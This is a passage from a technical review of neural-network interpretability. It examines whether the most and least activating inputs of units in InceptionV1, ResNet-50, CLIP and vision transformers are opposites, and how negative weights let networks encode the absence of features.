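| conv2d0 directions | colour and brightness | good at both ends | people guess the bottom image better than in later layers |
| mixed3b, unit 379 | orientation | good, in over 800 labelled images | labels given blind match the activations |
| mixed4d, unit 484 | none obvious | one published image per end | no test |
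| mixed5a directions | none obvious | good at the positive end only | people guess the bottom image worse than in conv2d0 |

The second condition is the easiest to skip, though it takes the least work to check. If Molnar's figure had included a dozen bottom exemplars for unit 484, readers could judge whether the eyes were typical. The first condition is too easy to satisfy, because a determined reader can find some dimension that connects any two pictures (for instance, wheels are artificial and eyes are natural). Testing what the dimension predicts guards against this. If "artificial versus natural" were the right dimension for unit 484, trees and rocks should suppress it as strongly as eyes do.

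### Related dog breeds in a newer network

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and its late layers may not be typical. In ResNet-50, a somewhat newer design, Hesse and colleagues found pairs of most and least activating patches that look far from arbitrary. They selected channels in the penultimate layer that matter for recognizing a particular class. The most activating patches from that class show, for example, parts of a Border Collie, and the least activating patches from the whole dataset show parts of a Leonberger, a much larger dog that also has long hair. They report that the pattern recurs across channels and illustrate it with three.

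They argue that chance is an unlikely explanation because ImageNet allows so many pairs of classes. This overstates the case a little, because about a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs, which gives a random patch roughly a one in ten chance of showing another dog. Several patches that all show the same breed would be much harder to explain by chance, but the patches in the three illustrated cases were hand-picked. Stronger evidence would come from counting, across all channels, how often the bottom patches come from a class closely related to the one at the top, and comparing that with how often random patches do.

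If the pattern holds up, late units have two related ends in a different sense. A Border Collie and a Leonberger share nearly everything a network might measure, from fur to head shape, and differ in a few details. A channel that is high for one and low for the other measures those details. The two breeds fit the first condition better than wheels and eyes do, though few people would call them opposites.

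The finding does not directly contradict the arbitrary pairs in mixed5a. Hesse and colleagues chose channels for their importance to one class, in the layer just before the classifier, where telling similar classes apart matters most. Hamblin and colleagues picked units at random and found directions by clustering, without regard to class. Running the guessing experiment on the ResNet-50 channels would show whether people can learn to look for the related breed.

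There is less evidence about the newest vision models. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3, but dropped bottom exemplars from their main experiments because of the shortcut they had found. They also studied sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. Their autoencoders keep only the 38 largest values at each image position and set the rest to zero, so a feature's output has practically no negative end to compare with the positive one.

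## What drives CLIP units below zero

In the late layers of InceptionV1, the stimuli at the two ends of a unit's range mostly look unrelated. Goh and colleagues report that units in the last convolutional layer of CLIP, by contrast, tend to have their lowest pre-activations on stimuli that a person could call, in a very abstract way, the opposite of what the unit detects. This is their impression, and they do not count how many units fit it. Typographic units seem less abstract. A detector of the ending "-ing", for example, roughly follows how many letters would have to change to turn a string into the target, so its lowest pre-activations should come from strings that are merely far from "-ing".

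The detailed evidence comes from three units, for which Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images. He had also labelled the curve images for InceptionV1.

### The Donald Trump unit

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. The unit responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him and to "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

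The researchers sampled about 650 images evenly across bands of activation, as they had for the curve detector. Filling the outermost bands can require checking millions of images. They measured activations in standard deviations from zero because a unit's raw values have no natural scale. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent of the images were related to Trump. The most negative images showed musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and LGBT symbols such as rainbow flags.

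Most images give values near zero, so even −4 standard deviations is unusual. In a normal distribution, about one value in 30,000 falls below that point. CLIP units have fatter tails, which Goh and colleagues describe as roughly exponential. A symmetric distribution with exponential tails would put about one value in 570 below −4.

The labels deserve some caution because, although the labelling was again blind, the labeller chose the categories after looking at the images and with a hypothesis about the unit in mind. One category combined Black and LGBT content. This assumes that the two have something in common, presumably their place in American politics, which is close to the conclusion the labels are meant to support.

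### Twenty more images and eleven speakers

Only four of the labelled images fell into that category. The researchers were surprised that all four were strongly negative, so they ran a second test. They searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each term before looking at any activations. The images reliably gave values of roughly −3 to −6. Images with broad symbols gave weaker negative values, such as −2.5 for a picture of several Black teenagers raising their fists. Rainbow flags and photographs of King consistently gave −4 or lower.

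This makes it unlikely that the original four images were a fluke, but the test had no control group. Searches for "gay rights" and "black rights" return many pictures of crowds, banners and printed slogans, any of which might lower the unit's activation. Searching for "gun rights" or "animal rights" would have shown whether protest imagery in general has this effect. The difference between broad and specific symbols is some evidence against protest imagery as the explanation, since a portrait of King contains no crowd or banner and still gives a lower value than the raised fists.

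A third test compared eleven public figures. The researchers searched for photographs of each person giving a speech at a microphone, removed those without a clear view of the face, and plotted the median activation for each person. From lowest to highest, the order on their chart is Nelson Mandela, Martin Luther King Jr., Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs, Adolf Hitler, Barack Obama, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Steve Bannon, Mike Pence and Donald Trump.

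Giving everyone a microphone removes one obvious difference between the pictures. Most photographs of King are black and white, but this probably doesn't explain his low position, because Hitler ranks above Jobs and Bezos even though most photographs of him are also black and white. Skin colour can't fully explain it either, because Obama ranks well above King and Mandela.

Clinton's ranking is the hardest to reconcile with the word "opposite". She ran against Trump in 2016, yet she ranks fourth, just above Cruz, a senator from Trump's own party. Goh and colleagues read the chart as a measure of how closely people associate each figure with Trump. On that reading, Clinton scores high because people often mention her and Trump together.

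The unit's activations also extend much further above zero than below it. Trump images pass 30 standard deviations, while images from the two rights searches reach about −6. Nearly all the images near the top share one subject, but those at the bottom are a mixture of rap, gaming, civil rights and flags. Even if each of these reliably lowers the unit's activation, "anti-Trump" describes the negative end much less precisely than "Trump" describes the positive end.

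### Mental illness and East Africa

The second unit responds most strongly to images of words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "psychology", and more weakly to sad or stressed faces and pictures of drugs. Its strongest negative values come from exercise, sports and music events, and many milder ones come from holiday photographs and people with their pets. This unit is the best evidence for abstract opposites in CLIP, because a single dimension, from unpleasant to pleasant states of mind, covers both ends and most of what lies between. Another possible description is that the unit partly separates event photographs from text about health, since people post pictures of concerts and matches to show an event and pictures of the word "anxiety" to discuss a condition.

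The third unit responds to East Africa, but most strongly to the word "Ghana", although Ghana is in West Africa. Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for it. The British flag, the Tesla logo and people of non-African descent gave negative values, as one would expect if the unit contrasts one region with others. But many of the strongest negative values came from military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues note that Ghana scores better on the Global Peace Index than most African countries, and suggest that the unit may have learned an "anti-association".

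The explanation that the Ghana unit has low activations for handguns because Ghana is peaceful came after the result, and nobody would have guessed beforehand that handguns were the opposite of Ghana. But the explanation does predict that units for other peaceful countries should also have low activations for weapons, and that units for countries at war should not.

CLIP has dozens of emotion units, but the published examples show only their positive side, such as smiles and the word "joy" for happiness, or wide eyes and "OMG!" for surprise. These units would be a good test of the claim because many emotions have an opposite that people agree on in advance. If the claim holds for CLIP's happy and crying units, crying faces should be among the lowest images for the happy unit, and smiles among the lowest for the crying unit.

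The researchers found all the negative examples for these three units by sampling a dataset or searching the web, and synthesized none of them by minimizing a unit's activation. In its 2021 announcement of the work, OpenAI defines feature visualization as maximizing a unit's firing, and the pictures it released for every RN50-x4 unit in Microscope, its online catalogue, follow that definition. A minimizing image for the Trump unit would help show which parts of the rights images matter. It might, for instance, contain rainbow stripes but no crowd.

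### Opposites or different topics

For each image, CLIP's training loss converts the image's similarity to every caption in the batch into a probability, then penalizes a low probability for the correct caption. This pushes each wrong caption away from the image in proportion to its probability. If the model assigns a probability of 0.09 to a caption about Pence and 0.0001 to a caption about Fortnite for a photograph of Trump, the push away from the Pence caption is 900 times as strong. Training therefore mostly separates images from captions that are easy to confuse with the correct one, and it doesn't treat opposites differently from other wrong captions.

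Pence and Bannon raise the activation of CLIP's Trump unit, so CLIP must rely on other units to tell them apart from Trump. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Hesse and colleagues found related dog breeds at the negative end.

A contrast between topics fits the results better. Captions about American politics in the late 2010s often mention Trump, Pence, Bannon and Clinton together, so a unit that is high for all of them helps to match such captions. Eminem and Fortnite belong to the same country and period but appear in different captions. If the unit has positive weights on general features of American fame, it may need negative weights on music and gaming to avoid activating for celebrities outside politics. A picture of a lamp would need no such correction and would give a value near zero.

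The contrast could also be one of audiences, if people who share pictures of Trump rarely share pictures of rappers or Pride marches. Some further searches could separate the possibilities:

| Images to test | If the contrast is political opposition | If it is topic | If it is audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| placards from anti-Trump protests | low | high | depends on who shares them |
| country singers popular with Trump voters | near zero or higher | low, like rappers | near zero or higher |
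| Clinton campaign posters | low | high | depends on who shares them |

The speech photographs already provide some evidence relevant to the last row. Clinton's high rank favours topic over political opposition as the explanation, though a speech photograph is weaker evidence than a campaign poster would be.

More generally, models trained on text may not put opposites at opposite ends. Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", occur in much the same sentences, so models that learn meaning from context usually place them close together. The mental illness unit may be an exception because captions for cheerful events and for psychological problems use different vocabularies.

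### What a unit subtracts from the output

Later work on CLIP examines which concepts an active unit counts against in CLIP's output, rather than which images give the unit a negative value. Goh and colleagues had already found an example. They approximated the match between "I feel intimate" and an image as a weighted sum of units, with a soft smile and a heart added and "sick" subtracted. An active "sick" unit therefore makes the sentence a worse match. This helps to distinguish a tender picture from one of someone visiting a patient, even though sickness is hardly the opposite of intimacy.

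Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, developed an automatic version for CLIP models built on Vision Transformers. In these networks, attention heads move information between parts of the image, and a neuron affects the output mainly through the heads in later layers. Adding up those paths gives the neuron's second-order effect, φ. For an image I, a single direction r in CLIP's shared space of images and texts approximates it well:

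φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

Here x(I) is a number that depends on the image, and b is the average effect. Because texts are also vectors in this space, the researchers can write r as a sum of text vectors with positive or negative coefficients. They chose up to 128 texts per neuron from a pool such as the 30,000 most common English words.

In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) adapted the idea to the ResNet family that includes RN50-x4. They mainly studied the larger RN50x16 and followed each last-layer neuron through one attention head at a time. The table gives some of the leading terms from both studies.

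| Component | Positive terms | Negative terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer neuron 391 | woodworking, cedar, heirloom | swelling |
| Transformer neuron 600 | tents, svalbard, miles | mountainous |
| Transformer neuron 974 | runners, races, expiration | dolphin |
| ResNet neuron 624, head 21 | butterfly, grizzlies | roses |
| ResNet neuron 2384, head 35 | routers | tutorials, spur |

None of these rows contains a convincing pair of opposites. Some negative terms are even associated with the positive ones. For example, people pitch tents in mountains, and butterflies sit on roses. This may be because the negative term corrects the positive one. The images with the largest effect for neuron 624 and head 21 mostly show butterflies on clothing. CLIP's vector for "butterfly" probably also partly represents gardens and flowers, so subtracting "roses" would bring the sum closer to the vector for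 a butterfly printed on a shirt.

The overall sign of r is also arbitrary, because r is a principal component, the direction along which the effects vary most, and −r describes that variation equally well. When Gandelsman and colleagues used whole descriptions instead of single words for neuron 974, a photograph of a race got a negative coefficient and a hammerhead shark a positive one, the reverse of "races" and "dolphin" in the table. The component's sign had probably flipped. Races and sea animals have opposite signs in both lists, so the contrast seems real, but it would be odd to call them opposites.

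The signs of these coefficients don't show which inputs drive a unit below zero. Bu and Gandelsman use values after the ReLU, which are never negative. A coefficient of −1.17 for "roses" means that when the neuron fires, the head moves the output away from "roses". Roses in a picture might lower the neuron's activation, raise it or leave it unchanged. The Transformer neurons use GELU, so their outputs barely go below zero.

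The results complicate the idea that each unit has one opposite. Replacing each ResNet neuron's effect with a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent. Using a separate direction for each pair of neuron and head kept it at 70.7. A single neuron therefore moves the output in several directions, each with its own opposite.

### A control from language models

Some researchers expect two-ended features to be common. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that many dimensions of meaning have two opposite ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and proposes sparse autoencoders whose features can take negative values. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built similar autoencoders for two language models and checked whether the two sides of a feature were opposites.

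The researchers sampled 150 features that were active on both sides and gave two AI judges text examples from each side, without activation values. The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 features and found a clear opposition in 2 of them, or 1.5 per cent. They found none among randomly paired sides, but the difference was not significant. They judged about 64 per cent of the real pairs unrelated, compared with 65 per cent of the random ones. Both judges identified all four clear opposites that the researchers had planted, so they could recognize opposites, although they agreed only moderately overall.

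The two sides still had opposite effects. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed a feature to its positive and then its negative extreme, the changes in the model's next-word predictions largely mirrored each other. On a scale where 1 is an exact reversal, the average was 0.83, while pushing both ways along random directions gave negative scores. So a feature's two ends can have opposite effects without having opposite meanings. The researchers' explanation is that training pairs things that rarely occur together, which is much the same as the topic explanation for the Trump unit.

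The rate of 1.5 per cent comes from language-model features and may not hold for CLIP units, but the control would be easy to repeat on CLIP. Researchers could show people the top images of one unit beside either its own bottom images or those of another unit, and ask which pairs are opposites. If the Trump unit's top images seem to contrast as much with the "Ghana" unit's bottom images as with the Trump unit's own, the opposition comes from the viewer.

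## How negative weights let one feature suppress another

Judging whether two sets of images look like opposites is partly subjective, but a unit's weights don't depend on the viewer. If a mixed3b unit has a large negative weight on a mixed3a unit, anything that activates the earlier unit at the right position lowers the later unit's activation. Interpreting that weight requires knowing what the earlier unit detects. In the 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. The circuits below come from that well-understood part of InceptionV1, and for some of them the researchers chose units because their weights were clean.

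### Curves that suppress other curves

A mixed3b curve detector has a 5×5 filter, so its weights on one earlier channel form a grid of 25 numbers. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe two such grids. If the earlier channel detects curves of the same orientation, the large positive weights trace a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. If the earlier channel detects curves of the opposite orientation, the weights are negative at every point along the curve.

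*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows the same circuit for four curve detectors, each turned 90 degrees from the next. Each has positive weights on the earlier detector that shares its orientation and negative weights on the other three. So curves at right angles to a unit's preferred orientation also suppress it. This fits the result in *Curve Detectors*, where a wide range of "opposing" curves gave unit 379 its lowest values.

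The negative weights probably also remove the echoes, the weak responses of earlier curve detectors to upside-down curves. Suppose one mixed3a detector gives 1.0 for a curve that opens upwards and 0.2 for one that opens downwards, and a second detector does the reverse. A mixed3b unit with a single weight of 1 on the first detector would still give 0.2 for the downward curve. Adding a weight of −0.5 on the second detector changes the unit's value to 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the upward curve and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for the downward one. The ReLU then removes the echo by turning the −0.3 into zero.

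The published grids leave out a ReLU, which changes what a negative weight in them can mean. InceptionV1 first compresses the mixed3a channels into a few intermediate channels, applies the ReLU, and then applies the 5×5 filter. The grids multiply the weights of the two steps together. A weight of −0.5 in a grid could come from a weight of 0.5 into an intermediate channel and −1 out of it, in which case the earlier unit can push the curve detector below zero by itself. It could also come from −0.5 in and 1 out. Then the earlier unit can only cancel whatever else excites the intermediate channel, and if nothing does, it has no effect.

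In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the curve-detecting circuit by building one without any training. They used a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. On drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, the artificial units gave roughly the same values as the natural ones. Their account of the circuit is therefore good enough to reproduce it. Setting the negative weights to zero and repeating the test would show how much the suppression contributes.

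### Dog heads facing left and right

The second circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers. In the first three, InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right. At each step the two pathways inhibit each other. Later units combine the pathways and respond to a head in either pose.

Olah and colleagues say that the mutual inhibition sharpens the contrast between the poses. Suppose a head turned partly towards the camera gives the left-facing unit a value of 0.8 and the right-facing unit 0.5. If each unit in the next layer has a weight of 1 on its own pathway and −0.5 on the other, the new values are 0.55 and 0.1. The left-facing value has gone from 1.6 times the right-facing value to 5.5 times.

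With weights of 1 and −1, a pattern that excited both pathways equally would leave both at zero, so the final unit would not respond even though it has positive weights on both. This resembles the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If the circuit works this way, right-facing heads should also be among the bottom exemplars of the left-facing units, which would be easy to check.

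In his talk, Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. The pathway therefore matters for classification, but removing a unit removes both its excitation and its inhibition of later units, so this result doesn't show what the negative weights do on their own.

### The right feature in the wrong place

A filter has a separate weight for each position, so one earlier feature can excite a unit in one place and suppress it in another. The car detector in mixed4c responds to wheels at the bottom and car windows at the top. Positive weights in those places would be enough to produce this preference. Negative weights on wheels at the top and windows at the bottom would also lower the unit's activation for an upside-down car.

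InceptionV1's detectors for a person beside an animal have this layout. Olah and colleagues show in the equivariance article that these detectors come in mirrored pairs. In each unit, the weights from earlier human detectors are positive on the side where the person should be and negative on the other side. The signs are reversed for the earlier units that detect animals, mainly dogs. If the person and the dog swap places, every feature that excited the unit now suppresses it. The bottom exemplars of such a unit could therefore show the same objects as the top ones, and someone who listed only the objects in each set would miss that they had swapped sides.

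*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a similar arrangement for texture. Fifteen mixed3a units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth content on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The article splits their weights into two components, one for fine detail and one for smooth content. Wherever one component excites the unit, the other inhibits it, and the two are nearly symmetric.

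The table shows the effect for a unit that prefers fine detail on the left, assuming each matching side adds 1 and each mismatched side subtracts 1.

| Image patch | Positive weights only | Positive and negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| fine left, smooth right | 2 | 2 |
| fine throughout | 1 | 0 |
| smooth throughout | 1 | 0 |
| smooth left, fine right | 0 | −2 |

The negative weights make the unit's response zero for uniform textures, such as a plain wall, and lowest for the reversed patch. Without them, the unit would respond at half strength to any uniform texture. The patches that give the highest and lowest values are opposites because the weights are symmetric. The same near-symmetry appears in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet.

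Colour units show that the strongest suppression can come from similar features rather than opposite ones. Olah and colleagues compared the weights between two layers for a set of units that detect one hue surrounded by another. Units in the first layer excite those in the second that detect the same hue and inhibit those that detect slightly different hues, while the weights between units for very different hues are near zero. In earlier layers, very different hues also inhibit each other. By the later layers the network has already separated those hues, so the inhibition is between similar colours. The Border Collie and the Leonberger in ResNet-50 fit this pattern, since there would be little need to separate a Border Collie from a car in a late layer.

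### What counts as an encoded absence

Negative weights can also make a unit depend on something being missing. Unit 314 in mixed3b detects double boundaries. It has positive weights on high-low frequency detectors where a boundary should be and negative weights on them where the object should continue unbroken, so its value stays high when no boundary appears in the unbroken part.

Hesse and colleagues give a general definition of this relationship. A unit z encodes the absence of a concept c in an input x if adding the concept lowers the unit:

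z(x with c) < z(x without c)

The definition is causal, so a correlation in a dataset doesn't satisfy it. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas labels units with logical formulas that can include NOT, but NOT in these formulas only means that the unit's active regions don't overlap with regions that contain the concept. The method could label a bed detector "bed and not car" because cars rarely appear in bedrooms, even if adding a car to the picture didn't change the unit's activation.

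The definition is otherwise permissive. Any decrease counts, however small, and the answer can differ from one input x to another. A concept can be any family of image patterns with a common effect on the unit, even if it has no name.

The definition is also hard to apply exactly to photographs, because adding one thing usually covers another. Pasting a page of text over a dog's snout would lower a snout detector's activation even if text itself had no effect on the detector. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, in their tests on ImageNet models, also paste random patches for comparison.

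### Why the unit also needs positive input

Hesse and colleagues show that a network can encode the absence of a concept by constructing a unit that does so. They assume that the layer below already contains a unit s that is active when the concept is present, and they give the new unit a negative weight on s.

That weight alone is not enough. If the unit's pre-activation is just −s, it is never above zero, so the ReLU returns 0 whether or not the concept is present. The unit therefore needs a source of positive input to hold it above zero when the concept is missing, so that s has something to subtract from. The construction allows three:

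| Source of positive input | Pre-activation | When the ReLU output is positive |
|---|---|---|
| another feature, p | p − s | p is present and s is absent or weak |
| an average of the layer below, m | m − s | the image has enough other content to outweigh s |
| the bias, b | b − s | s is absent or weak, whatever else is in the image |

If p = 3, the output is 3 when s is absent and 0 when s = 5. The unit encodes "p and not s", but its top images show only p. A reader would have to look at the negative end to find s.

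When a unit's positive activation comes only from its bias, b, its top images may have nothing in common, because every image without the concept gives the same maximum, b. The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a come close to this case. They have hardly any large positive weights, so the bias or many small positive weights must raise them above zero on a grey patch.

A bias is the most reliable source because it doesn't depend on the input. Another feature can also be a source if it, or something like it, is usually present. Hesse and colleagues expect this to be true of photographs, which are full of detail, but see a greater risk that it fails for sparse data, such as tables with many empty cells.

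In some networks, suppression doesn't require both positive input and a negative weight. A unit followed by tanh or leaky ReLU needs no positive input, because its negative values reach the next layer. And if a network normalizes a layer's activations, a concept can suppress a unit without a negative weight. Suppose three features have the values 1, 1 and 0, and the network divides each by their sum. A unit that adds the first two gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the third feature rises to 2, the normalized values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the unit drops to 0.5.

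### A motion detector with weights of 1 and −1

The hand-built network that separates left-to-right from right-to-left motion shows how easily the usual methods miss an encoded absence. It is based on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of fly vision. Rightward motion excites some fruit fly neurons, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator appears to grow, producing motion in several directions at once, so subtracting one direction from the other helps the fly distinguish it from something moving sideways.

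The network distinguishes a video with left-to-right motion from one with motion in both directions. The first output subtracts the right-to-left feature from the left-to-right feature, using weights of 1 and −1. The second averages the two features, using a weight of 0.5 for each. There are no biases. If each feature is 1 when its motion is present and 0 when it is absent, the first and second outputs are 1 and 0.5 for the one-way video, and 0 and 1 for the two-way video.

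The patch that most activates the first output shows left-to-right motion. A unit with weights of 1 and 0, which ignores right-to-left motion, would have the same top patch. The two units differ only at the negative end, where right-to-left motion gives −1 for the first output and 0 for the other unit.

Attribution also can't reveal a suppressing feature that is absent from the input. Hesse and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each pixel raised or lowered an output. It highlights the left-to-right motion in the one-way video, which contains no right-to-left motion to score. So they also computed the scores for the first output on the two-way video, where the right-to-left motion received negative scores. They call this non-target attribution, because it explains an output using an input from a different class.

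### A network that learned to detect missing green

The researchers chose the motion detector's weights themselves, so only their second model shows that training produces encoded absences. They generated 20,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, each containing 8 to 12 scattered pixels in shades of red, blue and their mixtures. Half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. It used two layers of two channels each and no biases, with only ten weights in total. Training such a small network didn't always succeed, so the researchers ran it five times and kept the best result.

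In the trained network, one first-layer channel responds to red and blue, and the other responds to green. The "no green" output has a positive weight on the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight on the green channel. This is the same construction as before, with red and blue pixels providing the positive input.

The top patches for this output contain only red and blue, and standard attribution highlights only red and blue pixels. The bottom patch shows green, and non-target attribution gives the green pixel a negative score. Someone who saw only the top patches and standard attribution would call the output a detector of red and blue pixels, and would expect a high value for an image with ten such pixels and one green pixel.

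Inserting a green pixel into images without one lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average, a drop of 0.33. The images contain about ten other pixels, so each contributes roughly 0.022, and one green pixel outweighs about fifteen other pixels. The green pixel must outweigh all the others because it determines the class no matter how many there are.

Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for the smallest swap between two images that changes the network's decision. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but the swap doesn't show whether the network relies on the presence of green for one class, its absence for the other, or both.

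Red pixels lower the "green" output, so it also encodes the absence of red. Hesse and colleagues find this surprising, because the red pixels carry no information about the class. A likely reason is that the output has no bias term, so if training pushes it below zero for images without green, only the other pixels can lower it that far. Red would then appear at the negative end because it is always available, not because it is the opposite of green. Other negative weights may only cancel interference between features in superposition, as Hamblin and colleagues point out.

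### From units to directions

Both small models have one concept per unit, but real networks often don't, so Hesse and colleagues extend the definition to directions. A direction v encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the activation along v, measured before the ReLU.

An earlier feature's effective weight on a direction v is the sum of its weights on the individual units, each multiplied by that unit's entry in v. If a feature has weights of 1 and −2 on two units, and v = (0.6, 0.8), its effective weight is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. The feature therefore suppresses the direction even though it excites the first unit. A concept that suppresses a unit may also have no effect on a direction that includes that unit.

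We can partly choose whether to describe a direction v as encoding the presence or the absence of something, because if v encodes the absence of green, −v encodes its presence.

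## Testing whether the images at the negative end suppress the unit

An image can produce a low activation because it contains something that suppresses the unit or because it lacks what excites the unit. To separate the two cases, Hesse and colleagues added content to photographs that already excite a unit and measured whether its activation fell. They tested VGG19 (an older convolutional network), ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet.

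### Pasting a patch into a corner

For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, the researchers took the 100 validation images that activate it most. They pasted a 48 × 48-pixel patch, about 5 per cent of the image, into a random corner and measured the unit's activation again. The patch was one of the unit's eight least activating patches, one of its most activating patches, or a random one. Random patches are a necessary control because any pasted square hides part of the photograph and adds unnatural edges. Because the images were picked for their high activations, almost any change is also likely to lower the unit's activation somewhat.

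| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, random patches lowered the mean activation by 10 per cent and the least activating patches lowered it by 68 per cent. In ResNet-50, the drops were 11 and 83 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of patch is about one and a half standard deviations in both networks, a large effect by most standards.

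Larger patches had a larger effect. In VGG19, the extra drop compared with random patches was 0.70 for patches 32 pixels wide, 1.74 for 48 pixels and 2.79 for 64 pixels. The two larger patches have 2.25 and 4 times the area of the smallest, and their effects were 2.5 and 4 times as large. The proportions were nearly the same in ResNet-50.

This suggests that a patch mainly lowers the unit's values at the positions it covers. The measured activation is an average over all positions, so it can fall a lot even if the unit's response to the rest of the photograph doesn't change. ResNet-50's last layer has 49 positions, and a 48-pixel corner patch touches four of them. If every position starts at 0.18 and the patch lowers those four to −1.66, the average falls to 0.03, as in the table.

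A purely local drop like this may have little effect on the classifier. If a ReLU set the four negative values to zero before the averaging, the mean would fall only from 0.18 to 0.17. The real network adds these values to those of an earlier layer before applying the ReLU, so a negative value can cancel a positive one. Even so, the drop in the table doesn't measure how much the classifier's input falls.

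### Why the transformer needed a different measure

ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 196 squares and represents each one by a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others, and the classifier uses only the class token. Hesse and colleagues found that pasting a patch hardly changed it. They therefore recorded each neuron's lowest value across the tokens and picked the 100 images for which this minimum was highest. Because the recorded values are minimums, their mean is negative even without a patch.

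A single token can lower the minimum, and a corner patch covers nine tokens. High values don't affect the minimum, which explains why the most activating patches gave about the same result as random ones. The drop from −0.18 to −0.24 shows that some patches push a neuron lower in one place than random patches do, but not that this affects classification. The class token stayed stable, which suggests that a single patch often has little influence there.

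### How many units, and in which layers

Activations for the least activating patches differed significantly from those for random patches in all 512 units of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences.

These counts can't be false positives from running many tests, since at the usual 5 per cent level chance would produce only about 100 significant units in ResNet-50. But they don't measure how large the effect is in each unit. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, show with simulations that a large enough sample makes even trivial differences highly significant. Even a hundred images per unit would let a paired t-test detect an average difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, though Hesse and colleagues do not name the test they used. The distribution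 of drops across units would be more informative than the counts, because the same average drop could come from moderate suppression in every unit or from strong suppression in some and almost none in others.

They also repeated the experiment in one block from each of ResNet-50's four stages:

| Stage | No patch | Random | Least activating | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
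| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the first stage, the activation remains about three times as high with random patches as with the least activating patches. It remains about five times as high in the last stage, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high in the middle stages. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the absence of simple patterns is useful in early layers and the absence of whole objects is useful in late layers, while the middle layers mostly build features from what is present.

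The ratios depend heavily on how high the initial activations were. In absolute terms, the extra drop in the first stage is no larger than in the middle ones, and only the last stage stands out. Neither comparison is quite right, because activations have a different scale in each layer. Dividing each drop by the typical spread of values in its layer would be better. Particular units may also be strongly suppressed even when the average effect is weak. In InceptionV1, some of the clearest cases are the curve detectors of mixed3b, well before the last layers.

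### What the selection of patches makes likely

The researchers chose the least activating patches for their low activations, then reported that these patches lower activations. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis and recommend using separate data to select cases and to test them. The problem is milder here than in their neuroscience examples, where selection picks up random noise. A network without noise gives the same patch the same value every time. The patches also had to lower the unit's activation in a new setting, next to content that strongly excites it.

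Even so, some drop was almost certain, provided that pasting in a patch with a low value also lowers the average over positions. Each unit's eight patches gave the lowest values among the 7.2 million from the 50,000 validation images. In a set that large, a few patches will give very low values for almost any function of an image, including a random direction in the layer.

Two further experiments would show how much of the drop is due to selection. One is to apply the same procedure to random directions and compare the sizes of the drops. The other is to name what a unit's eight patches have in common, collect new images of that thing without looking at their activations, and paste those instead. Goh and colleagues came close to the second experiment when they ran web searches for CLIP's Trump unit, but they did not paste the images into other images.

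Attribution gives some supporting evidence. Hesse and colleagues took the full images containing a unit's ten least activating patches and scored how much each pixel lowered the unit's activation. The average negative score was 178, compared with 112 for random images. The low-activation images came from the same selection, so they don't solve the problem, but they show that the low values involve negative contributions and not just missing excitation. The high score for random images also suggests that mild suppression, or noise in the method, is present almost everywhere.

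### When pasted patches change the prediction

A drop in one unit's activation does not necessarily change the network's prediction. For every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the unit that contributed most to the prediction and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches around the image's border. The predicted label changed for 84 per cent of the images, compared with 8 per cent when they pasted eight random patches in the same places.

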